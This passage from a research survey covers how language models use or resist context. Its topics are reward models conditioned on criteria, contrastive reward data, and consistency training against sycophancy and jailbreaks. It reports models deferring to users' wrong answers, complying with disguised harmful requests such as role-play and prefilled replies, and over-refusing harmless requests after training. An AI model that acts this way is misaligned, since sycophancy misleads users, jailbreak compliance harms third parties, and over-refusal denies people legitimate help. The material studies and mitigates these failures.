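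The refund example involves no conflict, because the policy itself sets the period at 14 days. A passage about Moore only reports his citizenship, so editing the passage doesn't change the fact. Developers could therefore avoid much of the problem by editing policies, contracts, stories and invented records, where following the document is the same as telling the truth. But a model trained only on those might still rely on its memory when a news article contradicts it, even if the article is more recent and correct.

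Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, want models to judge which contexts to trust. They give a model the same question alone, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint, and with irrelevant text. The correct answer is the same in all four contexts. Misleading hints turned correct answers into wrong ones at a rate of 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.7% for Seed 1.8. For training, they collect questions that a model gets right alone but wrong with the misleading hint, then run DPO to prefer the right response over the wrong one in all four contexts. This reduced the rate of answers changed by misleading hints from 35.0% to 16.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 20.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, without lowering accuracy in the other three contexts. Training on the misleading hints alone made the Llama model much worse at using correct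 ones.

The same response is preferred in all four contexts, so a model could fit this data perfectly by ignoring every hint. The tests show that it still uses good hints, since they include questions it can't answer without help. To teach the model directly to trust good hints, the training set would also need questions that it can answer only with the correct hint.

The two approaches also differ on what makes a response good. Bi and colleagues would treat a passage that calls Moore American as evidence to follow, while Sun and colleagues would treat it as a misleading hint to resist. Training on both without further information would give the model opposite labels for nearly identical contexts. The user's request has to determine which response is right, because "What does this passage say about Moore?" and "What was Moore's citizenship?" have different correct answers. Those two requests,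 with the same passage, would make a good symmetric pair.

For many requests, the best response would say that the passage calls Moore American and that this is wrong. Bi and colleagues would not count that response as faithful, because they require a faithful response to give the passage's answer without denying it or mentioning the true one.

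## Changing the criterion a reward model judges by

The standard for a good response depends on the request, so "What does this passage say about Moore?" and "What was Moore's citizenship?" call for different answers. Developers can also state the standard explicitly by putting a criterion such as "the answer should be brief" in a reward model's context. Changing the criterion should sometimes change how a good reward model ranks the same two responses.

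### Scores without a fixed total

A reward model can fit some comparisons between contexts that DPO's implicit reward cannot. If raters score every response to document B higher because the customers who bring it are friendlier, a reward model can add five points to each one. DPO can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely, so every context has at least one response whose implicit reward is zero or negative. If "30 days" and "14 days" are the only possible responses, no language model can make both of them more likely under B than under A.

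Ordinary training data doesn't teach a reward model to use this freedom well, because pairs within one prompt do not fix the general level of its scores. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. Comparisons across prompts would fix the levels, but only if the annotators shared a scale. When comparing a correct answer about a refund period with a mediocre poem, one annotator might consider which request matters more, another which was harder, and a third which response was more fun to read.

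Sun and colleagues' argument for comparing responses across prompts assumes such a scale. An annotator's personal bias can also do more harm in these comparisons, because dislike of one prompt's topic affects the label. When both responses share a prompt, that dislike lowers their scores equally and cancels out.

Annotators don't need a common scale to judge whether "30 days" fits a refund document, or to compare two responses under one stated criterion and then again under another.

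### Two essays that swap places

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets, which use that last arrangement. The motivation was that human annotators pick the same response only about 65% of the time. Much of this disagreement may come from prompts that don't specify what the user wants. For example, a doctor and a patient could reasonably prefer different answers to the same medical question.

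GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples, arranged in pairs with opposed criteria. In the pair about pineapple on pizza, one response mentions vitamin C and a Canadian cook who invented the dish in the 1960s, while the other discusses sales and supply chains. The first response is preferred if the criterion is nutritional facts and history, and the second if the criterion is economic impact on the food industry. A reward model that ignores the criterion picks the same response both times, so it gets exactly one of the two examples right and scores 50%.

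In a second version of the data, a short scenario replaces the criterion. One scenario describes a student writing for a nutrition class, and its counterpart a student preparing for a business competition. The researchers tested several judges on 1,000 held-out pairs, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on about 34,000 examples drawn from RPR and a general preference dataset.

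| Judge | No criterion | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2, 7 billion parameters | 50.3% | 79.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model, before training | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral reward model, after training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

People who checked 100 examples of each version agreed with the labels 97% and 95% of the time, so the trained model had almost no room to improve. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* acknowledges that the test is easy, because the researchers chose clear labels over difficulty. The winning response often repeats the criterion. For example, one criterion is about "the economic impact of pineapple on pizza", and the matching response promises to examine "the economic benefits of pineapple on pizza". A judge could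 do well by counting shared words, without noticing that the prompt in this example asks for a five-paragraph essay and both responses are one paragraph long.

GPT-4 Turbo also wrote both the training and the test examples, so Multifaceted Bench, a set from another research group, is a fairer test of the training. In this set, a system prompt supplies the standard. The Mistral model's accuracy on it rose from 67.9% to 78.7%, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.0%.

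The researchers also tried criteria that no ordinary preference data would contain. In one, they told the judge "We are seeking bad examples" and instructed it to rate poor responses higher. A judge that followed this criterion would agree with the original human or GPT-4 labels much less than half the time. Training lowered the Mistral model's agreement from 50.5% to 29.3% on a set of GPT-4 labels, but only from 64.8% to 51.8% on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots. On those conversations, the trained model had stopped favouring the better response but had not learned to favour the worse one.

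Another criterion asked for nonsensical responses and random ratings, and the researchers treated 50% agreement as ideal. The trained model came close, at 53.5% and 54.2%. But that target is doubtful, because a criterion that favors nonsense is a good reason to rate the worse response higher.

### When nobody states the criterion

Most users never say what they want a response judged by, so a system has to guess. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses under the user's criterion c. Let Δ̂(c) be the judge's estimate given that criterion, and Δ̂(ĉ) its estimate given a guess ĉ. Then

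|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the judge's error when it has the correct criterion. The second is the change in its estimate caused by a wrong guess. Suppose the user wants the essays judged on economics, which makes the essay about sales better by 2 points. A judge that is sensitive to the criterion estimates 1.8 with the economic criterion and −1.8 with the nutritional one. If the system guesses nutrition, the error is 3.8, with 0.2 from the first term and 3.6 from the second. A judge that ignores criteria and rates the essays equally has an error of only 2. Training a judge to follow its criterion therefore increases its error when it is given the wrong one.

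The Chatbot Arena results fit this. When GPT-4 guessed a criterion from the prompt and the two responses, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%, and the untrained model scored slightly higher, at 79.3%. When GPT-4 had also seen which response the user chose, the trained model reached 90.9% and the untrained one 85.9%. No deployed system could use criteria written this way, since they leak the answer, but the result suggests that the quality of the guesses limited accuracy.

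A user's past choices can help a reward model predict which response they will prefer. The researchers invented five users, had GPT-4 Turbo judge the test set as each of them would, and then had it infer a profile of each user from a few choices. The trained model agreed with the users 52.8% of the time with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile.

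### Tying the score to the prompt

RPR needs a pair of opposed criteria for every example, which ordinary preference data doesn't include. Reward models also keep much of their accuracy even when the question is deleted, so other researchers have changed the training objective instead.

One approach is to remove known shortcuts. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise the mutual information between the reward model's internal representation of a pair and a label for a bias, such as which response is longer. They apply this penalty to length, flattery and formatting. The developer has to name each bias in advance, and a model that no longer scores responses higher for being long can still score them without using the prompt.

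*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARP, a method intended to directly reward responses for using the prompt. It is based on the idea that a reader should be able to work out the question from a good answer.

1. They collect 20,000 prompts with four responses each, from different sources. The four share a subject but differ in style.
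2. They convert each response into a sparse list of features and train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. Since the four responses have the same target, features of style are of little use to the decoder.
3. For any new response, the score s is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. A low s means that the response fits its prompt.
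4. The reward model then trains on

L = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ + k(s⁺ − s⁻) )

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and k is a constant. If the preferred response fits the prompt better, the added term is negative, so the reward model has to produce a larger gap to reach the same loss. If it fits worse, the reward model can stop sooner. With unlimited data and training, the result would be the ordinary reward minus k times s.

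The decoder recognizes style well. Given a response and a longer or more flattering rewrite of it, s was lower for the original 87.7% of the time. But s was lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance on 300 pairs. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that s adds something human labels lack. The result also weakens their argument that the method widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses, because that argument requires s to be lower on average for preferred responses. In the training data, the average is only slightly lower.

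Lu and colleagues set the constant k to 64,000 for the larger of their two reward models, so a difference of 0.001 in s contributes 64, far more than a normal gap between rewards. They switch the extra term off when the preferred response's s is higher by more than 0.005, which happens for about 7% of pairs. A model that reached the theoretical optimum would rank responses almost entirely by s and would do little better than chance on a preference benchmark. The trained model did much better than that, so the term probably works as a filter, with the model continuing to learn from pairs where s agrees with the human label and learning almost nothing from pairs where s disagrees.

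The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds training examples designed to break the link between style and preference.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4 | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Hard chat | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 89.7 | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Reasoning | 82.9 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| All pairs | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |

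On a model with 2 billion parameters, RRM scored higher over all pairs, 75.5 to 74.5. Lu and colleagues also had to adapt RRM to their own training loss, so these results may understate how well it works.

Safety scores fell for both sizes of CARP model because the decoder gives refusals poor scores. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon shares little with the request, whereas helpful instructions fit it closely. The cut-off at 0.005 is meant to limit this problem.

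A test with rewritten responses gives more direct evidence that the reward model uses the prompt. GPT-4o-mini or a similar rewriting step produced two long versions of a good answer, one of which drifted off topic. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. With CARP, it did so 64.2% of the time.

However, Lu and colleagues warn that s may reward answers that are on topic but false. For example, the two refund documents differ in only one number, so their embeddings are probably almost identical, and "30 days" would get nearly the same s with either document.

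### Wrong answers borrowed from other prompts

Reusing responses makes the prompt matter with less work. If a response is preferred with its own prompt and rejected with another, a reward model can't succeed by judging the response alone. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with web pages, without human labeling. It cuts each document in two, treats the real second half as the preferred continuation of the first, and uses the second halves of other documents as rejected ones. Training on 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical text steadily improved scores on two versions of RewardBench for starting models of several families and sizes.

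The same trick failed with images. Li, Fan and colleagues, an overlapping group, trained reward models on captions from the web. When every rejected caption belonged to a different image, training accuracy reached 99%, but on Multimodal RewardBench the reward model did worse than the untrained model it started from. Their theory explains how this can happen. With unlimited capacity, the learned score approaches

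s(x, y) = (1/β) · log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) + C

where p is the distribution of real captions for image x, q is the distribution of rejected ones, and C is a constant. If the rejected captions come from random other images, q is simply how common a caption is overall. The score then measures how strongly the caption and the image are associated, and the subject alone is usually enough to tell. A picture of horses needs a caption about horses. Whether the fence behind them is red or blue hardly affects the training loss.

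The reward model also seems to have learned a length preference, because it did especially badly on the part of the benchmark where length matters most. This is odd, since every caption appears on both sides of the comparison. Perhaps a longer caption has more words that can match the picture.

Nobody has established why the method worked for web pages and not for captions. One possible reason is that the web pages were mostly about mathematics. If all the candidate endings are about mathematics, the reward model can't identify the right one by its subject and has to use details of the beginning.

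For images, the remedy was to change one fact in the real caption, such as "a red fence" to "a blue fence". String replacement did this for 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. Most of the final training mixture consists of altered captions for the same image, and 15% comes from other images. Training adjusted only a small linear layer, with as few as 2,048 parameters, on top of a frozen vision-language model. On VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 66.9% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 54.2% to 68.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

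These edits change the response, but the loss also compares across inputs. In each batch of eight, it compares the score of every real caption with the score of every altered caption, each scored with its own image, so seven-eighths of the comparisons are between different images. The labels make sense because they concern a quality that can be compared across images. A caption without a planted error should score higher than a caption with one, whatever the two images show.

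What the reward model learns still depends closely on the errors in its training data. Li, Fan and colleagues split the altered captions by whether a standard image encoder could detect the error, and trained a reward model on each group. The model trained on detectable errors scored 59.7% on the main benchmark, and the one trained on errors the encoder missed scored 60.3%. The second model did better on questions about hallucination (78.4% to 72.0%), while the first did better on reasoning (63.4% to 56.8%). Another reward model was trained mainly on mistakes made by the system whose answers it would later rank. Using it to choose among that system's captions cut the share containing an invented object by 5.1 percentage points, although its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%.

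### A contrast across written principles

A language model can also serve as its own judge. Self-supervised alignment with mutual information (SAMI), a method from Fränken and colleagues, uses written principles in place of criteria. SAMI contrasts principles as well as responses, and invented log-probabilities for two summaries of the same post illustrate how the two contrasts differ.

| Log-probability | Short summary | Long summary |
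|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | −20 | −90 |
| "Be long-winded" | −22 | −85 |

The contrast across principles compares entries within a column. The short summary is more likely under "be concise" by 2, and the long one is more likely under "be long-winded" by 5. Both are in the right order, with small losses of 0.127 and 0.007. The contrast across responses compares entries within a row. Under "be long-winded", the short summary is still more likely by 63, which gives a loss of 63. This loss comes from the difference in length, not from an error by the model. Every extra word lowers the probability of a text, so a long summary is less likely than a short one under almost any principle.

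Holding the response fixed removes this problem, because its length is the same on both sides. Fränken and colleagues derive the row contrast by assuming that the sampled responses are equally probable overall, but long and short responses are not. In this example, training would push hard to make the long summary more likely, which may contribute to the bias towards length that they report. DPO is less affected because it compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model.

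A judge that follows criteria should also handle ones it has never seen. Fränken and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on 15 principles for summaries, such as "talk like a pirate", and tested it on five more. It beat the untrained model in 60% of comparisons on the training principles and 63% on the new ones. When it reasoned about the principles before writing, it won 68% and 67%. With 250 posts per test, the differences between training and new principles are small enough to be chance, so the skill seems to carry over.

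The model that writes the principles doesn't have to be strong. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote principles for Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model. After training, Mixtral's summaries beat those of Mistral-7B-Instruct 65% of the time. With principles from Claude 3 Opus, they won 68% of the time.

### A preference that applies only sometimes

In all these cases, the right policy is to follow whatever criterion the context contains. *PairPref* tests a situation where that policy fails. An assistant remembers that a user wants food to be painfully spicy, and the user asks, "What should I order?" In one version, the user is ordering a bowl only for themselves. In the other, the user will share the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user has the same preference in both versions, but it should decide the order only in the first.

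The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs, built around 45 preferences. In one test, the assistant chooses among the four fixed replies. In the other, it writes its own answer, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judges whether the answer relies on the preference and suits the situation. The table shows results for five of the eight models, all from 2026.

| Model | Choosing: right in both situations | Writing: relied on the preference in both | Writing: right in both situations |
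|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Grok 4.6 chose the reply that follows the preference 75.1% of the time when it should have and 57.4% of the time when it shouldn't. If its errors in the two situations were independent, it would get about 32% of pairs right. It actually got 23.6% right, which is a sign that it often chooses the same reply in both situations.

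The other models appear much better at choosing replies than at writing them, but they can partly answer the choosing test without knowing the preference, because the situation can suggest the answer. For example, someone with hiccups needs mild food, whatever the user likes. When the researchers removed the assistant's memories, five models still picked the preference-following reply 30% to 40% of the time in the situations that suited it, and under 3% of the time in the others. That gap is more than half as large as the one they had with the memories.

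When models write their own answers, they tend to look for a way to satisfy the preference anyway. In one example, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn's coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it recommended skipping the urn and visiting another shop later.

Checking whether the preference is relevant to the request does not help, since a preference about spice is relevant to any question about food. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. A score that measures fit to the subject, like the one in CARP, would have the same weakness. Telling the models that a preference can be true without being applicable helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra wrote two good answers in 26.8% of pairs,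 up from 17.9%, but it still relied on the preference in both situations 54.0% of the time.

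## Social pressure and disguised requests: context that should not change the answer

A customer's belief that the refund period is 14 days does not change the 30-day policy in document A. A chatbot that switches to "14 days" is sycophantic, meaning it accommodates what users seem to believe or want at the expense of sound judgement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognize as false, because the user appears to support it. Excessive praise for a user's work is also sycophancy, but they found no consistent evidence that it comes from the same mechanism. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in 2025 after its sycophancy frustrated users. *Position* (2026) cites this case when it describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance.

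### An equality instead of an inequality

Let x be a question about refunds with document A in the context, and let x′ be the same context with the sentence "It's 14 days now" added. Consistency training aims at an equality:

π(y | x′) = π(y | x) for every response y

An input-varied pair aims at an inequality, for example that "30 days" should be more likely under x than under x′. Both concern the same quantity:

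g(y) = log π(y | x) − log π(y | x′)

Training on the input-varied pair raises g for "30 days", and consistency training brings it to zero.

Which of them is right depends on who wrote the added sentence. If a customer wrote it, it expresses a mistaken belief about a policy that only the shop can set, and g should be zero. If the shop's owner added it to the chatbot's instructions, it sets a new policy, and the chatbot should switch to "14 days". The wording, the document and the question are the same in both cases. No loss function can determine which case applies, so someone has to judge relevance before training starts. A wrong judgment trains the chatbot either to ignore the owner or to believe any customer.

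The equality also has useless solutions, such as always answering "30 days". If the chatbot gives "30 days" a probability of 0.8 under x and 0.5 under x′, lowering the first to 0.5 satisfies the equality just as raising the second to 0.8 does. Most methods avoid this by freezing the model's behavior on x and training only its behavior on x′.

### Copying the answer to the plain question

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method, works on the model's output. The model answers the plain prompt, and fine-tuning then makes the same answer more likely under the altered prompt:

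L_BCT = −log π(y₀ | x′), where y₀ is the starting model's response to x

Butcher's counterfactual DPO also moved a response from one prompt to another, but it weakened the link between prompt and response only as a side effect, while BCT does so on purpose.

Activation consistency training (ACT), the researchers' own method, works on activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it reads the prompt. It penalizes the squared distance between the activations for the altered prompt and those the starting model had for the plain one. The comparison needs matching text, so it covers only the final stretch that the two prompts share. ACT never trains on a response. A preliminary test suggested that the method could work. When the researchers copied the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read the altered prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the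 time, up from 49%.

They trained five models on multiple-choice questions in which the user expressed a preference for a wrong answer. One baseline was DPO under the altered prompt, with the model's answer to the plain prompt preferred over its answer to the altered prompt. Another was fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

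| Model | No training | Old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

ACT and BCT improved every model, though Gemini, which had the least room for improvement, gained only 0.7 points from ACT and 3.2 from BCT. BCT also lowered Gemini's accuracy on the unaltered questions by 1.2 points. Fine-tuning on the old answers cut that accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, which is a good reason to have a model generate its own targets.

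DPO did best on the smallest model and made Gemini more sycophantic. One possible reason is that Gemini usually didn't follow the suggestion even before DPO. If its answers to both prompts were correct, DPO would have treated a correct answer as the rejected response.

### Disguised harmful requests

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as a role-play, so that a model complies with something it refuses when asked directly. Consistency training takes its target from the direct request, so it teaches the model to refuse the disguised version as well. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the direct request and complied with the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each averaged over two test sets.

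| Training | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Answered harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Old answers | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |

After BCT, the model's answer rate fell most on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Part of the reason is how Irpan and colleagues chose the best run, since some milder runs reduced helpfulness less. The training data probably also contributed. Every disguised prompt in the data has a refusal as its target, so a model can fit them all by refusing whenever it detects a disguise, which it was supposed to ignore. Adding harmless requests in the same disguises, with helpful answers as targets, would rule this out. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in suitable data would help, but they tested each method alone.

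### Fresh responses and internal targets

BCT fixes its targets before training, so the model never trains on the mistakes it currently makes under the altered prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model respond to the altered prompt x′ throughout training. A frozen copy of the starting model, π₀, then scores the same response as if it had followed the plain prompt x. Training reduces

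log π(y | x′) − log π₀(y | x)

averaged over the model's own responses. That average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The method scores one response in two contexts, much like the retrieval reward of Tan and colleagues. They reward a large difference because the supporting document ought to matter, and Han and colleagues penalize it because the added text ought not to.

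Averaged over three models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with the new method. BCT also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on tests of science, instruction-following and mathematics by 15 to 35 points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original scores. Against an automated attacker trained separately on each model, the new method blocked about 99% of disguised harmful requests. BCT's figure is uncertain because the paper gives 87% in one place and about 95% in another. Han and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO.

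The method was also used where the extra text is relevant. The frozen copy is given a safety fact, for example that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the model in training gets only a request for a toddler's snack recipe. Their responses should still match, because the fact is true whether or not anyone mentions it, so the model in training has to respond as if it had been given the fact too.

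*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares places in the network where training can enforce consistency. Besides BCT and ACT, it tests matching the activity of the feed-forward layers and matching attention, the weights that determine which earlier words each word draws on. On kinds of suggestion left out of training, matching attention cut the users' influence to about 2% of its original size, and matching the feed-forward layers cut it to 19%. Both methods did much better than BCT.

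BCT did better than the internal methods on problems that arise during the response. One attack writes the first few words of the model's reply so that it begins by agreeing to a harmful request. BCT reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The internal methods had almost nothing to train on, because the prompt before those words is the same in both versions. Another test rejected the model's answers for up to 20 turns, which leads some Gemma models to produce text that resembles distress. BCT nearly eliminated such text, while all three internal methods made the problem worse.

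Training a model to resist one kind of pressure can also weaken its resistance to another. After BCT taught Gemma-3-27B to stay calm under rejection, its compliance with disguised harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. BCT on disguised requests cut sycophancy by more than half but left compliance with such requests at 51%, so it isn't clear what the model had learned.

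### Losing good corrections along with bad ones

A model that learns to ignore added text may ignore text that matters. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) looks for this problem in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It trains both models with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching, using the same questions for all four methods. Rate matching, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning to make a model give the suggested answer as often with the suggestion as without it.

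The test used questions that the models got wrong on their own, and added either the correct answer or another wrong one as a suggestion. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drops for correct and wrong suggestions differed by at most 7 percentage points. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar problem in older models. After fine-tuning against sycophancy, they accepted only 27% to 47% of correct answers from a user who admitted to being unsure.

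This is a drawback, but not clearly a fault. "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence, and a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell whether the suggestion is right. Shapira and colleagues argue that one should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, correct and incorrect suggestions should lose equal influence. A model would have reason to trust unsupported suggestions if they were usually correct, but 80% of the suggestions in the training data were wrong.

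In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect, and BCT made Llama slightly worse than before training. The models had mostly learned to discount suggestions that came before the question. Gupta and colleagues also took a few attention heads known to carry suggestions to the answer and reset them to their state without the suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, so the original mechanism was still active.

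A test is better if it includes real evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) let a model answer and then gave it one of two kinds of feedback. If the answer was correct, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right one. The model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. The researchers trained models with DPO on pairs from the first case only and on pairs from both cases. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

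| Test | Pressure pairs only: gives in | Pressure pairs only: accepts evidence | Both kinds: gives in | Both kinds: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA, obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER, fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA, mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

When trained only on pressure pairs, the model gave in less on all four tests, but it also became far less willing to accept evidence in fact-checking. Training on both kinds of pairs removed that loss and improved both behaviors on three of the four tests. This worked less reliably on other models. Qwen3-8B, which already seldom gave in, improved on both behaviors in only one test. Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviors depend on many of the same attention heads and neurons, which may be why they are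 hard to separate.

Shapira and colleagues found the same connection in recent commercial models. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer that the user suggested 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 often rejected good corrections too. System prompts that warned only about deferring to the user also made models less responsive to other sources. Opus 5 may be more confident in its answers than Sonnet 5, but a difference between models can't explain this effect within a single model.

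Shapira and colleagues then set 1,000 of the billions of weights in two open models to zero, choosing weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to outside sources, about a third of the original weights were selected again.

The connection may be weaker when models have room to reason. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), giving in and self-correction look like two results of a single tendency to change answers when a model can't finish its reasoning. When it has enough room to reason, the two separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Gupta and colleagues required an immediate one-letter answer, so their results may not apply to models that reason first. A model's errors can also offset each other. *BASIL*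 (2025) found that when a model gave evidence too little weight, pressure sometimes happened to move its estimate closer to the rational one, so removing the effect of pressure would make such a model's estimates worse.

### Pressure crossed with opposite evidence

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, put the equality and the inequality into one training set. Each question Q comes with evidence C that supports an opinion and evidence C′ that supports the opposite. P is pressure from a user who holds the first opinion. They require

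π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | C, Q)

π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q)

and the same equality for C′. One question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. C describes a Finnish pilot whose recipients kept working, and C′ describes a study that found people would work less. The user supports the policy each time, first as a student, then as an economist, then as a Nobel laureate.

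| Model's habit | Evidence in favor | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user | supports the policy | supports the policy |
| Stubbornly opposes the user | opposes the policy | opposes the policy |
| Follows the evidence | supports the policy | opposes the policy |

The two kinds of evidence form a symmetric pair, so only the last habit is right both times.

The dataset has 800 such groups in mathematics, physics, politics and general opinion. For each piece of evidence, the model's response without pressure serves as the standard. A separate classifier estimates the probabilities that a new response agrees with the standard (e) or contradicts it (k). Training uses GRPO with five reward terms.

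| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − k |
| Context fidelity | e |
| Position consistency, only when the evidence opposes the user | e − k |
| Agreement penalty | subtracts 1 for hedging, plus the probability that the response agrees with the user's opinion |
| Factual correctness, only in mathematics and physics | e |

A response that takes no position has e and k near zero, so it earns the full reward for pressure resistance. Mohsin and colleagues added the position term to close this loophole, but that term, e − k, is just the sum of the first two terms minus 1. With equal weights and no agreement penalty, following the evidence scores 2 without the position term, taking no position scores 1, and giving in scores 0. With the term, the scores are 3, 1 and −1. Taking no position still scores halfway between the other two, and GRPO rescales the scores within each group anyway.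 The hedging penalty does more to discourage empty answers, though it relies on detecting particular phrases.

In an early version of the training, the model collapsed into short, hedging replies. The researchers then gave no reward to replies under 60 words, fine-tuned first on responses without pressure, and penalized drift from the starting model more strongly. Replies stayed long after these changes, but a long reply can still lack substance. The agreement penalty also has a drawback, since it applies even when the evidence supports the user and the model is right to agree.

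Across seven models, the share of pressured responses that did not contradict the standard rose from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions and from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual ones. An empty answer counts as a success on this measure. The gains were larger on a separate test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, a kind of pressure that was absent from training. Sycophantic answers fell by about 16 percentage points on each of five models, but Llama-3.1-8B still gave them 55.0% of the time, down from 71.5%.

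It is much less certain whether the models still followed the evidence. The main text defines one score as the average probability that responses to opposite evidence contradict each other, so higher is better. But one reported value is −0.78, and an average of probabilities can't be negative. An appendix defines the same score as a correlation, where a high value means the model gives in more as pressure rises. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.30 to 0.42, which is an improvement under the first definition but a deterioration under the second. The other evidence score has the same problem. Joint accuracy over the two kinds of evidence would settle this, since giving in, stubbornness and empty answers would all score zero.

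### Consistent and false

An honest model says what it has reason to think true. Sycophancy looks like a failure of honesty because the model answers correctly without social pressure but tells the user something else under it. Consistency training makes the two answers match without checking whether the resulting answer is true. A chatbot that told every customer "14 days" with document A in its context would satisfy the equality.

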